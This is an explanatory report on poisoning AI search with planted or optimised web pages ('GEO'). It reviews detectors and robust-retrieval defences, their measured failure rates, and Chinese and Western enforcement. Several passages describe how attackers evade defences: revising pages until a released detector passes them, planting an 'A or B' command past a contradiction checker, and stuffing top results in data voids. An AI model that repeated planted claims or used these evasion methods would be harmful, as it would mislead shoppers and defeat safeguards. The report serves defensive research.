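Without a defence, 239 of the 741 answers (32%) stated the false claim outright. Another 347 (47%) hedged it or gave it alongside the truth, and each of these counts as half a success in the rates below.

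| Defence | Attack success rate | Passages blocked when one page was distorted | Passages blocked when all pages were clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | – | – |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 54.0% | 0.61% | 0.43% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 52.5% | 0.83% | 0.65% |
| C-GEO Guard (built for the study) | 29.2% | 10.27% | 2.30% |

The IBM and Meta filters made almost no difference, and IBM's improvement was too small to be statistically significant. Both filters sort text into categories of harm, such as violence or hate. A fluent sentence claiming that the Apollo-9 tracks sleep better than hospital equipment fits none of these categories. The filters could catch it only by detecting that the claim is false, which they were not trained to do.

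The third safety tool, from Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, checks whether the retrieved pages support the finished answer. This check can't work well against a planted page, because the planted page supports the false answer. With Qwen, the tool refused 4.9% of answers based on clean pages and only 3.2% of those based on a distorted one. With Llama-4, the attack success rate was only 0.4%, but the tool refused nearly everything, including 98.4% of the answers based on clean pages. A test that used only attacks would have made it seem effective.

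With Llama-4, the attack success rate rose from 54.7% to 56.9% when IBM's filter was used, with 74 answers worse and 57 better. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the filter removed clean passages that contradicted the false claim. That could explain some of the changes, but the filter blocked only 0.61% of about 2,780 passages, or around 17, so it can have altered the evidence for at most about 17 of the 131 answers whose scores changed. The rest must have another cause, perhaps variation between runs or in the scoring, and the small effects of the two general filters may also be partly noise.

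### A detector trained on planted claims

The study's own detector, C-GEO Guard, did much better, cutting the attack success rate by 26.5 percentage points, a relative reduction of 47.6%. The number of answers that stated the false claim outright fell from 239 to 111.

The detector is a small model with 184 million parameters that turns each passage into an embedding. Zheng and colleagues trained it on 293 distorting rewrites of pages that were not in the benchmark. Training moved the embeddings of distorting passages away from those of honest rewrites and ordinary text. The researchers then averaged the embeddings for each of eight kinds of trick, such as fake authority or invented citations, to get a typical example of each. The detector blocks a new passage if

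maxₖ (e · cₖ) ≥ 0.90

where e is the passage's embedding and cₖ is the average for trick k. All the embeddings have length 1, so this is the same cosine similarity that retrievers use.

Most of the passages in the distorted condition came from the four unaltered pages, so the table's 10.27% is not the share of planted passages that the detector flagged. On a separate set of labelled passages, the detector flagged 64.6% of the distorting ones and 2.6% of the clean ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.84 raised these rates to 89.5% and 10.7%.

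These rates matter more when planted text is rare. If 100 of 10,000 passages are planted, a threshold of 0.90 catches about 65 of them but also removes about 257 honest ones, so four in five removed passages are honest. At 0.84, it catches about 90 and removes about 1,059 honest ones. Users may lose little when an honest passage is removed if other pages give the same information, and answers to clean questions stayed about as accurate with the detector as without it. The publisher of the removed page loses more than the user does.

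It is less clear what the detector has learned. It can't check facts, so it must recognise how the rewriting model presented its invented claims. Two tests suggest that it learned more than the style of a single model. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting under the same instructions, the detector cut the attack success rate from 55.7% to 22.1%. When GPT-5.5 followed new instructions that didn't require the claim to appear three times, the detector cut the rate from 50.6% to 34.4%, a relative cut of 32.0%. Part of the original 47.6% cut therefore probably came from regularities in the first set of instructions.

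Even the new instructions came from the same research group, and its attackers didn't know about the detector. The researchers have released the detector to users who acknowledge that it is intended for defensive research, so a vendor could download a copy and revise its articles until they pass. In the shopping study by Bagga and colleagues, this kind of revision got manipulative listings past the ranking models. Zheng and colleagues also didn't test languages other than English, commercial services, or several planted pages that agree with one another.

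The results for fake reviews are the most relevant to product campaigns. Pages with invented ratings and testimonials had the highest success rate of the eight kinds of attack, 62.8%, and the detector reduced it only to 44.9%. These figures are rough because they come from only 13 questions.

### Demoting pages that somebody has optimised

Li and colleagues study a different problem, in which the attack pages are accurate rewrites with no false claims. Their defence, GEO Defender, has two stages meant to keep these pages out of the answer.

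The first stage adjusts a small reranker that scores ten candidate pages and keeps five. The researchers left the original reranker unchanged and trained a small add-on to correct its scores. For any set of scores s, they calculated each page's share,

π(d) = exp(s(d)) / Σ exp(s(d′))

where the sum covers all ten candidates, and then the correction that the add-on makes to it:

r(d) = log [π_adjusted(d) / π_original(d)]

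If the original reranker gives a page a share of 0.30 and the adjusted one gives it 0.10, the correction is log(1/3), or about −1.1. Training reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [r(honest page) − r(optimised page)])

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly each comparison counts. The loss is small when the add-on demotes the optimised page relative to the honest one. The researchers used two kinds of comparison. One set the optimised page against its own original, and the other set it against a different relevant page. A further term in the loss discouraged the add-on from favouring one honest page over another.

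The second stage gives the answering model written rules for judging sources. Another language model wrote the rules by comparing answers that relied on an optimised page with answers that avoided it. The rules list both warning signs and reasons to trust a page, so that the model doesn't discard too much. Under these rules, the model should use some pages normally, use others only as a fallback and ignore the rest. The answering model needs no retraining, which matters to a service that rents its model from another company.

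The researchers built both stages from 36 examples and tested them on 616 others. They counted an attack as successful if the answer cited the optimised page. They also counted citations of honest pages and reported the total as a percentage of the count before anyone optimised a page.

| Models tested | Defence | Answers citing the optimised page | Honest citations, relative to unattacked answers |
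|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five | None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| | Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| | Fixed warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| | Both stages | 6.2% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.5 only | None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| | Adjusted reranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| | Written rules only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| | Both stages | 5.0% | 86.7% |

The five models included Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the result extends to recent, capable systems. The defence also worked against four rewriting methods that the researchers had left out of the construction set, though less consistently for two of them. When a language model was used to compare the answers with unattacked ones, there was almost no change in average quality. For GPT-5.5, the reranker alone looks like the better choice, because adding the rules halved the remaining attacks but also lowered honest citations from 98.8% to 86.7%.

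More importantly, many of the citations counted as successful attacks may be ones that an accurate, relevant page would have received anyway. Li and colleagues don't report how often the models cited the same page before it was rewritten. The unadjusted reranker placed the optimised page in the top five of ten in 56% of tests, while chance alone would put it there 50% of the time. A defence that only removed the unfair advantage would return the page to its earlier citation rate. GEO Defender probably pushes it well below that rate, to 6.2%.

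The two studies differ on which pages to remove. C-GEO Guard is meant to keep accurate pages that a model has reworded to attract citations, but GEO Defender would count them as attacks. If an honest company hired a consultant to tidy up its specifications, its page would pass C-GEO Guard, but GEO Defender might remove it. GEO Defender's 94.1% figure doesn't reflect this harm, because the honest pages in its test were ordinary search results that the researchers hadn't optimised.

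Neither study tested the typical paid campaign, in which many new articles praise one product and appear to come from different authors. GEO Defender might demote such articles if their style matches its examples, but it might miss them because they aren't rewrites of good pages.

### Weighting sources by reliability

A service can also reduce a page's influence without removing it, by combining relevance with a score for the source:

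final score = relevance × reliability

Suppose a small laboratory publishes a detailed test of sleep trackers. Its page scores 0.9 for relevance but only 0.4 for reliability, because few people have heard of the site. A well-known newspaper that mentions sleep trackers in passing scores 0.5 for relevance and 0.9 for reliability. Multiplying the two scores ranks the newspaper higher, at 0.45 to 0.36, although the laboratory's page answers the question better.

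AI search already favours established sites. Chen and colleagues compared the sites that AI search systems retrieved with a public ranking of popular domains, and found that most systems favoured the top 5,000. ChatGPT's share of links to highly ranked sites was nearly 50% above Google's. This preference probably keeps out a lot of low-effort spam. But popular sites can still be inaccurate, and the researchers warn that trusting them too much encourages attackers to abuse them, for example through comments or redirects. A reliability score for a whole site would penalise the laboratory's page while helping a planted post on a popular portal.

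Liu and colleagues suggest two narrower measures. The first limits how much any one site can contribute to an answer. The vendor put the 13 posts they bought on five sites, so with a limit of one page per site, those posts could have filled at most five places. They point out that such a limit could worsen answers to narrow questions for which one specialist site is the best source. The second measure gives less weight to recent posts by ordinary users, which is milder than blocking user-generated sites altogether, as the Cornell researchers tried. Liu and colleagues haven't evaluated either measure.

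None of these studies measures how reliability weighting affects small publishers, though it seems fairly clear that it puts them at a disadvantage. A new company's website has little traffic and few links, whether or not the company is honest. If AI search rarely uses that website, the company can wait for independent coverage or pay someone to post on a site that AI search favours. According to Wang Dingtao, small and new brands are already the most eager buyers of this paid posting. A heavier penalty on unknown sites would give them another reason to buy it.

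Scoring individual authors or accounts would be fairer than scoring whole sites. A careful reviewer on a small blog could earn a good score, and a new Sohu account would no longer get Sohu's score automatically. But the service would need a long record for each author, and vendors already sell posts from accounts with long records.

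## Answering reliably when some sources are planted

Any filter that leaves most legitimate pages in place will let some planted ones through. A service can still limit the damage by changing how the model uses the pages it receives. In ordinary AI search, the model reads all the pages together, so one planted page can change how it treats the rest. Several defences instead have the model read each page separately and then combine the results.

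### One answer per passage

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the best known of these defences. Suppose a shopper asks how many days a wristband runs on one charge, and the retriever returns ten passages. RobustRAG asks the model the question once per passage, showing it only that passage each time, so a planted passage can affect only one of the ten answers. If a passage doesn't help, the model replies "I don't know".

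The answers may phrase the same fact differently, such as "seven days" and "it runs for seven days", so the software can't just count identical answers. One version of RobustRAG counts keywords:

1. The software extracts the informative words and short phrases from each answer. A word counts once per answer, however often the answer repeats it.
2. It discards words that appear in too few answers. The cut-off is min(α × n, β), where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short factual questions, the researchers set α to 0.2 and β to 3.
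3. The model writes the final answer from the remaining words, which it receives in alphabetical order and without the passages.

The other version combines probabilities. Before each token of the answer, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token separately for each passage. The software adds up each token's probabilities across the passages and picks the token with the highest total. No passage can add more than 1 to any token's total. For longer texts, the leading token must also be ahead by a set margin. If it isn't, the software uses the token that the model would have chosen without any passages.

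### What the certificate guarantees

RobustRAG's main attraction is its *certificate*, a proof that the answer to a particular test question will be correct whatever an attacker writes in a limited number of added passages. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the defence, and can choose where the added passages rank. The researchers produce it by starting from the clean passages, working out every final answer an attacker could cause, and checking that the worst one is still correct.

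The main tests allowed one planted passage in ten. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, the defense certified 71% of multiple-choice questions about the news. When the model had to write a short answer instead, the keyword version certified 38%. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG, so the protection didn't reduce accuracy here.

An answer without a certificate can still stay correct under a real attack. When Xiang and colleagues added a false passage written in the style of PoisonedRAG, ordinary RAG gave the attacker's answer to 80% of the short-answer news questions. The keyword version of RobustRAG gave it for 15% and answered 72% correctly. The false passage repeated its claim ten times, but repeating a word within one passage doesn't increase its count. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

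Producing a certificate requires the correct answer, so a live service can't attach one to its replies. The guarantee is also weaker when an attacker edits a page the retriever already returns, for example by adding a comment to a Reddit thread. An edit can spoil the most useful passage, while an added page displaces only the lowest-ranked one. The share of short-answer questions the keyword version could certify fell from 38% to 28% under this kind of attack.

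### Ten passages, with two or six planted

Suppose the honest passages say that the wristband runs for seven days and the planted ones say thirty. Each honest passage leads the model to give "seven" a probability of 0.9 and "thirty" a probability of 0.02. Each planted passage leads it to give "thirty" a probability of 1. The totals are then:

| Planted passages | Total for "seven" | Total for "thirty" | Answer |
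|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 | 8 × 0.02 + 2 = 2.16 | Seven days |
| 6 of 10 | 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 | 4 × 0.02 + 6 = 6.08 | Thirty days |

A simple vote gives the same results, 8 to 2 and then 4 to 6. An answer is certain to win such a vote if its lead over the runner-up among the honest passages is greater than the number of planted passages. If all eight honest passages agree, their answer leads by eight, which two planted passages can't overcome. If they split 5 to 3, two planted passages can produce a tie, so the leading answer isn't guaranteed to win.

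When five of the ten passages are planted, the lead among the honest passages can't exceed five, so no answer can be certified. Xiang and colleagues could still certify answers to more than half of the multiple-choice questions when three were planted.

They consider one planted passage a realistic number because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top search results. That is reasonable for an attacker who hacks a website or sets up a single false page. A stuffing campaign, however, tries to fill as many of the top results as it can, and each planted passage that gets in has its own vote.

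Fewer than six planted passages would often be enough. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) found that, on average, 26%, 31% and 19% of the Google results for three sets of test questions contained the correct answer word for word. These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers used the short extracts on the results page, which Google often cuts off. Even so, perhaps only three of ten honest passages would support the right answer, and four planted ones could outvote them.

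In a data void, the model answers "I don't know" for every genuine passage. RobustRAG drops those answers, so only the answers from planted passages count toward the final answer.

### Recommendations have no correct answer to certify

Unlike a question about battery life, "Which wristband should I buy?" has no correct answer. Honest reviewers disagree, which helps the attacker. Suppose seven honest passages recommend five brands, with two votes each for two brands and one each for the other three. Three planted passages recommending the Apollo-9 then win the vote with 30% of the passages.

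Xiang and colleagues certified longer texts by having a language model score biographies from 0 to 100 against a reference. The certified scores averaged between 39 and 51, depending on the model and method. Someone could certify buying guides the same way, but they would first have to write a reference guide. A guide could also score well overall and still include a paid recommendation.

A more modest guarantee might be more useful. The keyword cut-off can keep out any product mentioned only in planted passages, as long as there are fewer of those passages than the cut-off. When all ten passages produce an answer, the settings for short questions give a cut-off of two. This removes a name that appears in only one planted passage but keeps one that appears in two, and the model receives the surviving words without their counts. The settings for biographies, 0.4 and 4, raise the cut-off to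 four and would keep out a product mentioned only in three planted passages.

Xiang and colleagues did not test this extension of the method. It would also filter out a good new wristband that only one careful reviewer has tried. The protection is weakest in a data void, because the cut-off is lower when fewer passages produce an answer. If only three do, the stricter settings give a cut-off of 1.2, which two planted passages are enough to pass.

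Li and colleagues object that defences such as RobustRAG are designed for planted text that contains a falsehood, a hidden command or an answer chosen by the attacker. The accurate rewrites they study need not contain any of these.

### Clusters and the model's own knowledge

Some defences look for suspicious agreement among documents before the model answers. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) converts the documents into embeddings and groups them with K-means clustering, which assigns each embedding to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. It then removes documents that lie too close to a centre, on the assumption that texts written to attack the same question share phrasing or a template.

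That assumption fits attacks in which one program writes all the texts in the same way. The articles in the second Apollo-9 test imitated different kinds of source, so a clustering filter has less shared structure to find. A stricter limit might still catch them, but it would also remove honest reviews that agree with each other.

Clustering also does little against a single planted page. *TrustRAG* (2025) starts with clustering too, but a planted document could survive that step when one document in five was planted. TrustRAG therefore draws on what the model already knows about the question, resolves conflicts between that knowledge and the documents, and has the model assess the result. The researchers found that resolving conflicts mattered most. When they left out the final assessment, the attack still succeeded in 2% to 32% of cases, depending on the test.

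The model's training data helps it reject a claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. It helps much less with a wristband that went on sale last month, because the data contains nothing about the product, whether or not it's genuine. Treating unfamiliar claims as suspicious will favour established brands, but otherwise the check does little in a data void. These steps also require the model to generate more text before it can answer.

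### Finding the largest group that agrees

ReliabilityRAG also has the model answer from each page separately, but it uses these answers only to choose which pages to keep. A second, smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The software then finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If several groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages. For example, if pages 1, 2 and 3 agree, and pages 1, 2 and 5 agree, it keeps pages 1, 2 and 3.

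The answering model then reads the selected pages in full. RobustRAG's keyword version passes on only keywords, which loses much of the detail that a long answer needs. On biography tasks with no attack, GPT-4o-mini scored 80.1 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 61.2 with RobustRAG.

Shen and colleagues also tested both methods on short questions about the news. These are GPT-4o-mini's scores when one of ten passages contained false information:

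| Method | Correct without an attack | Correct with the false passage ranked first | Correct with it ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

With Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG raised the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. Most of the extra time went to answering from each passage separately, while the contradiction checks took 0.03 seconds.

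ReliabilityRAG also has a mathematical guarantee, but it gives a probability of success instead of certainty. If at most a fifth of the pages are planted and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes, the chance of selecting a planted page shrinks quickly as the number of pages grows. In simulations with an imperfect checker, the method worked when up to about three of ten pages, or seven of twenty, were planted.

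### When a high rank is no protection

For larger sets of pages, ReliabilityRAG relies more heavily on rank. It draws two pages at random, has the model answer from them, and repeats this twenty times. It then looks for the largest group of answers that agree. Higher-ranked pages are more likely to be drawn, with weights of

w(i) ∝ 0.9^(i − 1)

where i is the page's rank. With 50 pages, the first gets about 10% of the total weight and the last about 0.06%.

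Shen and colleagues report that this version still performed decently when an attacker controlled 20 of the 50 pages. However, those were the 20 lowest-ranked pages, which together have only about 3.7% of the weight, while the top four have about 35%. If an attacker controlled the top four, a draw of two pages would have about a 43% chance of containing no planted page. In the researchers' worked example, the guarantee requires this chance to be above half, so it would not hold.

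Shen and colleagues think planted pages are unlikely to reach the top positions because search companies have spent decades making those positions hard to manipulate. That is a fair argument for subjects that many pages cover, but planted pages can easily rank first in a data void. The experiments don't test the argument directly, because the researchers reordered Google's results with a model that scores relevance, then put false text at chosen positions. Content stuffing is designed to raise relevance scores, so a high score is poor evidence that a source is reliable.

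Recommendations create another difficulty, because the checker has to determine whether a page recommending the Apollo-9 contradicts a page recommending a rival. If it treats them as compatible, the planted page stays in. If it treats them as contradictory, honest reviewers who recommend different products also contradict one another. The largest group that agrees may then be the planted one, as it would be in the example with three planted passages and five rival brands.

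### Tests against attackers who know the defence

Shen and colleagues tried to defeat their own method by planting a command that told the model to give both the correct answer and a false one, because the checker rarely treats "A or B" as contradicting "A". When the planted page ranked first among 50, the method selected it for 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4%. But accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose the correct answer when it also had pages that supported only that answer.

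This is reassuring for factual questions, but less so for shopping. A planted list that recommends two famous wristbands and the Apollo-9 has the same "A or B" form. It agrees with the honest reviews, so it is likely to get through. The seller succeeds even if the Apollo-9 is only one of several options in the answer.

Such tests usually cover a single attempt, but a real seller can keep revising. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, simulated five rounds in which a seller rewrote product pages and the service updated a warning to its model about the tricks it had detected. The warning's benefit faded quickly, and the pages accumulated unsupported claims and made-up details.

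Xu and colleagues argue that penalties alone give sellers no reason to improve their pages. If better pages also tend to be more heavily optimised, a strong penalty removes good evidence as well, so the service's best choice is to weaken it. They propose giving credit for facts that a reader can check:

adjusted suspicion = suspicion − credit for supported facts

An earbud page would get credit for making its battery life, sweat resistance and weight easier to find, but none for adding "expert-recommended". The service orders pages in the model's context from least to most suspicious, without removing any. Across three sets of questions, this method beat the strongest alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points on a score that combines resistance to manipulation with usefulness.

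However, the service wouldn't do much against a campaign of new articles. It measures suspicion by comparing a page with its earlier version, and gives credit for facts that the earlier version supports. A new article has no earlier version, so it starts with neither. Also, a seller who put a false battery life in the original page could later get credit for making it more prominent.

Li and colleagues found that written rules for judging sources, developed with one model, also worked on others. When the rules were combined with the adjusted reranker, attack success rates on those other models were between 4.06% and 9.09%. But the rewriting methods in these tests weren't designed to get around the defence.

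### Counting origins instead of pages

The voting methods fail against content stuffing because they treat every page as a separate witness. Since five pages by one writer provide little more evidence than one, a service should count independent origins instead. A standard statistical correction gives a rough idea of the difference:

effective number of sources = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here n is the number of pages, and r measures how strongly they depend on one another, from 0 for independent pages to 1 for copies. Suppose six planted pages have an r of 0.9, and four honest ones have an r of 0.2 because some of the reviewers read each other's work. The planted pages count as 6 / 5.5 ≈ 1.1 sources and the honest ones as 4 / 1.6 = 2.5. The honest pages therefore get more weight, although a vote that counts each page equally would favor the planted ones 6 to 4.

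The difficult part is estimating r, and scholars who compare old manuscripts have a useful method. If two copies of a text contain the same unusual mistake, one scribe probably copied the other, or both used the same source. Agreement on something true is weaker evidence of copying, because independent writers can both get it right.

An invented phrase such as "black-hole-level battery life", like a shared mistake, can suggest that two articles have a common origin. Suppose half of a campaign's articles use it, but only one in 10,000 unrelated reviews would. If one article contains the phrase, finding it in a second multiplies the odds of a common origin by 0.5 / 0.0001, or 5,000. Odds of 1 to 100 would become 50 to 1. The service could compare every pair of articles this way, link those that probably share an origin, and give each linked group one vote. Twelve passages require 66 comparisons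 and fifty require 1,225, which software can do quickly if each comparison is simple.

Posting times, account histories and common ownership of websites could also help show whether sources are independent. Original work is evidence of independence too. A reviewer who publishes her own photographs and a table of measurements probably wore the band. Two honest tests of its sleep tracking should give slightly different results, so if six supposed tests all report exactly 94.7% accuracy, the figure probably came from a single source.

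The shared source may be the manufacturer's specification sheet, which honest reviewers often use, so the service has to assess independence for each claim separately. If a reviewer copies the battery life from the manufacturer but measures the sleep tracking herself, her review is independent evidence only about the sleep tracking. If the service counted whole pages as one source because they share a specification, it would discard her test.

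A vendor who knows that a service counts a claim's independent origins can vary the wording and invent different measurements for each article. The service would then depend more on signals outside the text. Counting origins also can't establish that a claim is true, since independent reviewers can make the same mistake. It would still make a campaign more expensive, because the vendor would have to create sources that look independent as well as pages that read differently.

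### What the answer can tell the user

The service can tell users when the evidence is poor, and the defences already produce some of the information it would need to do so. RobustRAG counts how many passages gave the model an answer, and ReliabilityRAG records which answers conflict. If the model answered "I don't know" for eight of ten passages, the service should tell the user that the evidence is thin. RobustRAG's probability version sometimes uses the model's own knowledge when the passages don't settle the next word, but the reader can't tell from the answer when this has happened.

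Three kinds of notice would be particularly useful for product questions:

| Notice | What the service needs to know | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Only one independent source supports this claim" | Which pages probably share an origin | It may merge honest reviewers or miss a careful campaign |
| "This source sells the product" | Who owns the site or paid for the page | The seller may use another company's site |
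| "I found no independent test" | Whether any source reports its own measurements | The search may miss a real test or accept an invented one |

The wording matters because the service can be wrong. It can accurately say "I found no independent test" even if one exists somewhere, but a search can't establish that no test exists. For the Apollo-9, the service could report that it found several recent articles with the same unusual phrases and none with measurements. That would warn the shopper without accusing anyone or claiming to know who wrote the articles.

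Identifying a seller should be easiest when a company ranks itself first on its own website. The service could compare the site's owner with the recommended brand and put the notice beside the recommendation, so shoppers can see it without opening the reference. This comparison would miss the "brand authority statements" that First Page Sage places on its other clients' sites.

We don't yet know whether any of this would change what people buy. Xiang, Shen, Li and their colleagues scored answers for accuracy, quality or citations and didn't study shoppers. Xu and colleagues gave their warnings to the model, not the user, so their results don't show how a person would respond to them.

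Researchers could test a notice's effect directly by randomly assigning shoppers to see the same answer with or without it, then recording which product each person chooses. If 30% choose the planted product without a notice and 20% choose it with one, about 290 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The researchers should also measure how often the notice puts people off a good product. Many legitimate new products have only one independent review, so a notice about thin evidence would appear on answers about them too. People may stop reading the notice if it appears on most answers. If it appears rarely, they may assume the service has checked every answer without one, which would help any campaign the service misses.

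## Platform penalties, law and incentives

The defences described so far act on pages. When they work, the seller loses little because another article is cheap to produce. Search companies can increase the seller's losses by penalising the sites involved, and regulators can fine the people behind them.

### Google's spam policy

In a March 2025 version of its policy, Google defined spam as web content designed to deceive users or manipulate its systems to rank highly. The current wording, from May 2026, covers techniques for getting content featured prominently, such as attempting to manipulate rankings or generative AI responses, so a failed attempt also counts. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that this includes using spam tactics to get a brand, not just a site, into AI answers.

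Google doesn't define manipulation of AI answers any further, so publishers have to infer what counts from its older rules. One bans creating multiple sites to hide the scale of bulk content. Another covers spam accounts and forum posts. A third requires publishers to mark links in paid articles so that they pass on no ranking credit. But a planted article doesn't need a link, since AI search can pick up a product's name from the text.

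The *site reputation policy* comes closest to covering paid placement. It applies when a site hosts someone else's page mainly because the site already ranks well, so it might cover the statements that First Page Sage places on its clients' websites. The policy allows press releases, forum posts and advertorials aimed at the site's own readers, and vendors use similar channels. In the European Economic Area, Google doesn't demote pages by hand under this policy, but it may rank the part of the site that hosts them separately from the rest.

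Sites that break Google's spam rules may rank lower in its results or disappear from them. Automated systems find most violations, and human reviewers can impose a *manual action*. If a site keeps trying to get around the rules, Google may exclude it from features such as Top Stories or remove more of its pages. These penalties apply only to Google's services.

Evidence of enforcement since May is indirect, partly because Google notifies site owners through their own accounts. Ray suspects that Google now treats self-promotional lists differently, while Peec AI saw no sign of systematic filtering.

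### Pledges and a trade standard in China

ByteDance and Alibaba defended their assistants after the March broadcast. An article from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing organisation whose founders include Alibaba and Tencent, reports that the operators of some major chatbots then labelled commercial content more clearly and adjusted their recommendation algorithms. It doesn't name the chatbots or report how well the changes worked.

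Some GEO companies had made promises before the scandal. Chen Guici (2026) reports in *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞* (roughly, "3·15 Gala exposes the AI-poisoning trade and a dangerous flaw in the algorithms behind large models") that 14 GEO-related companies launched an industry initiative in November 2025. Ten companies signed a safety pledge on GEO in February 2026, a month before the broadcast.

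In September 2026 the China Association of Commercial Advertising published a five-part standard for GEO. It is voluntary, so it matters mainly if clients write it into contracts or regulators refer to it. According to Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, the standard bans vendors from promising "absolute control of model output" and requires every contract to list results the vendor can't promise. These rules seem incompatible with the guarantee Caixin Global reported, that 80% to 90% of investors would see a client's version of its earnings.

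The standard also asks vendors to run each test at least 30 times, and to measure visibility only with questions about a product category, because a question that names a brand nearly always produces an answer that mentions it. Even 30 runs leave a wide margin. If a brand truly appears in half of all answers, the 95% range is

±1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ ±18 percentage points

The platforms Sohu and Zhihu helped draft the standard and also hosted six of the 13 posts that Liu and colleagues bought for $14.

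### Chinese law and the first fines

China's market regulator had made AI-generated advertising a priority in January 2026, two months before the broadcast. In April it began a six-month campaign against illegal internet advertising. etnet's *《中國監管》市監總局：開展半年整治行動，嚴打互聯網廣告違法行為* (roughly, "Market regulator launches half-year campaign against illegal internet advertising") lists six areas of work, including AI-generated advertising and "matrix-style" advertising, meaning promotion through many coordinated accounts.

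Lawyers disagree about how well existing Chinese law covers GEO. Johnson (2026), in *Regulating AI Marketing In China*, writes that most authorities and commentators think it already applies. The Advertising Law bans false claims and requires advertisements to be identifiable, and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers manipulated reputations. Shen Cheng, a partner at the law firm JunHe, told Chen Guici that the law doesn't specify whether feeding content to an AI system counts as advertising. He compared this to paid search results, which Chinese rules classed as advertising only after the death of Wei Zexi, a student with cancer who had chosen a hospital that ranked high on Baidu.

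Regulators avoided that question in the first fines, which were for false statements. In May 2026, inspectors visited Beijing Baifu Technology, a GEO vendor, and found six awards on its office wall that it had paid to have made. Its website claimed a score of 99.6, a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. Yang Liang (2026), in *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元* (roughly, "GEO vendor that gave itself awards fined 50,000 yuan"), reports that Baifu had adapted these figures from competitors' publicity and placed them on several platforms to improve its position in AI search. Baifu had served 27 companies. The district regulator fined it 50,000 yuan, about $7,400. Baifu accepted the decision but said its clients had suffered no harm.

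A second vendor, in Shenzhen, received the same fine. ITHome reported in October 2026 that the company investigated what AI models tend to cite, then posted invented industry ratings on several social platforms (*给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款*, roughly "Shenzhen GEO vendor fined 50,000 yuan over ads planted in AI"). The regulator treated this as false advertising under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and a related set of internet rules.

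These are small sums. Caixin Global put the price of GEO for one listed company at about 50,000 yuan a quarter, so one quarter's fee from such a client would cover the fine. Fines for other misleading conduct involving AI can be even smaller. National Law Review's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026) includes a 5,000-yuan fine for a company that had exploited DeepSeek's name.

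Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026), competition-law scholars at Nankai University, explain in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (roughly, "Clarifying the boundary between GEO 'optimisation' and 'poisoning'") why regulators may prefer false-advertising cases. In those cases, a regulator doesn't have to prove that an AI system cited an invented ranking or that the ranking fooled anyone. To show that a vendor disrupted the AI service itself, the regulator would need evidence of technical interference and its effects, and a single AI answer wouldn't be enough. Chen and Zhu suggest combining repeated tests with records of unusual citations and of when the articles appeared.

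This leaves a gap for campaigns in which every article is accurate. Chen Bing and Zhu accept that such a campaign can mislead as a whole, but say that publishing often isn't unlawful in itself. Neither fine involved such a campaign.

### Rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain

The main Western rules on fake reviews don't mention AI answers, and no published decision yet appears to apply them to pages planted for AI search.

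In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned businesses since October 2024 from writing, selling or buying reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. It also bans a company from presenting a review site it controls as independent. Each knowing violation can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. The rule defines a consumer review as one posted on a site or platform that collects reviews, so an invented customer in a blog article would be covered only if the claim counted as a "testimonial", which depends partly on what consumers are likely to believe. A seller could argue that only software read the article, but the software passed the claim on to consumers. Fake experts and hidden payments can also fall under the general ban on deceptive practices.

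The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans commissioning false consumer reviews and paying for editorial content without making the payment clear. It also requires search services to disclose payments for higher rankings, but only payments made to the search service. A GEO vendor's client pays the vendor instead, and the search service may not know about it.

British law applies more directly to vendors. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and bans offering services that help traders obtain them. It requires anyone who publishes consumer reviews, or information derived from them, to take reasonable steps against fakes. An AI summary of customers' opinions could arguably count as such information. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of global turnover without going to court. A flattering article by a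 supposed expert isn't a consumer review, though, so a regulator would have to rely on the Act's wider rules on misleading practices and hidden advertising.

### Who could be liable

The *seller* ordered the campaign and profits from it. Liao Huaixue, a partner at Tahota Law Firm, says in the World Internet Conference article that regulators give limited weight to a seller's claim that it did not know its contractor's methods. However, a seller that asked for accurate articles and never saw the fakes is less to blame than one that requested them. Chen Bing and Zhu would normally hold the seller mainly responsible if it directed the fabrication or knowingly allowed it.

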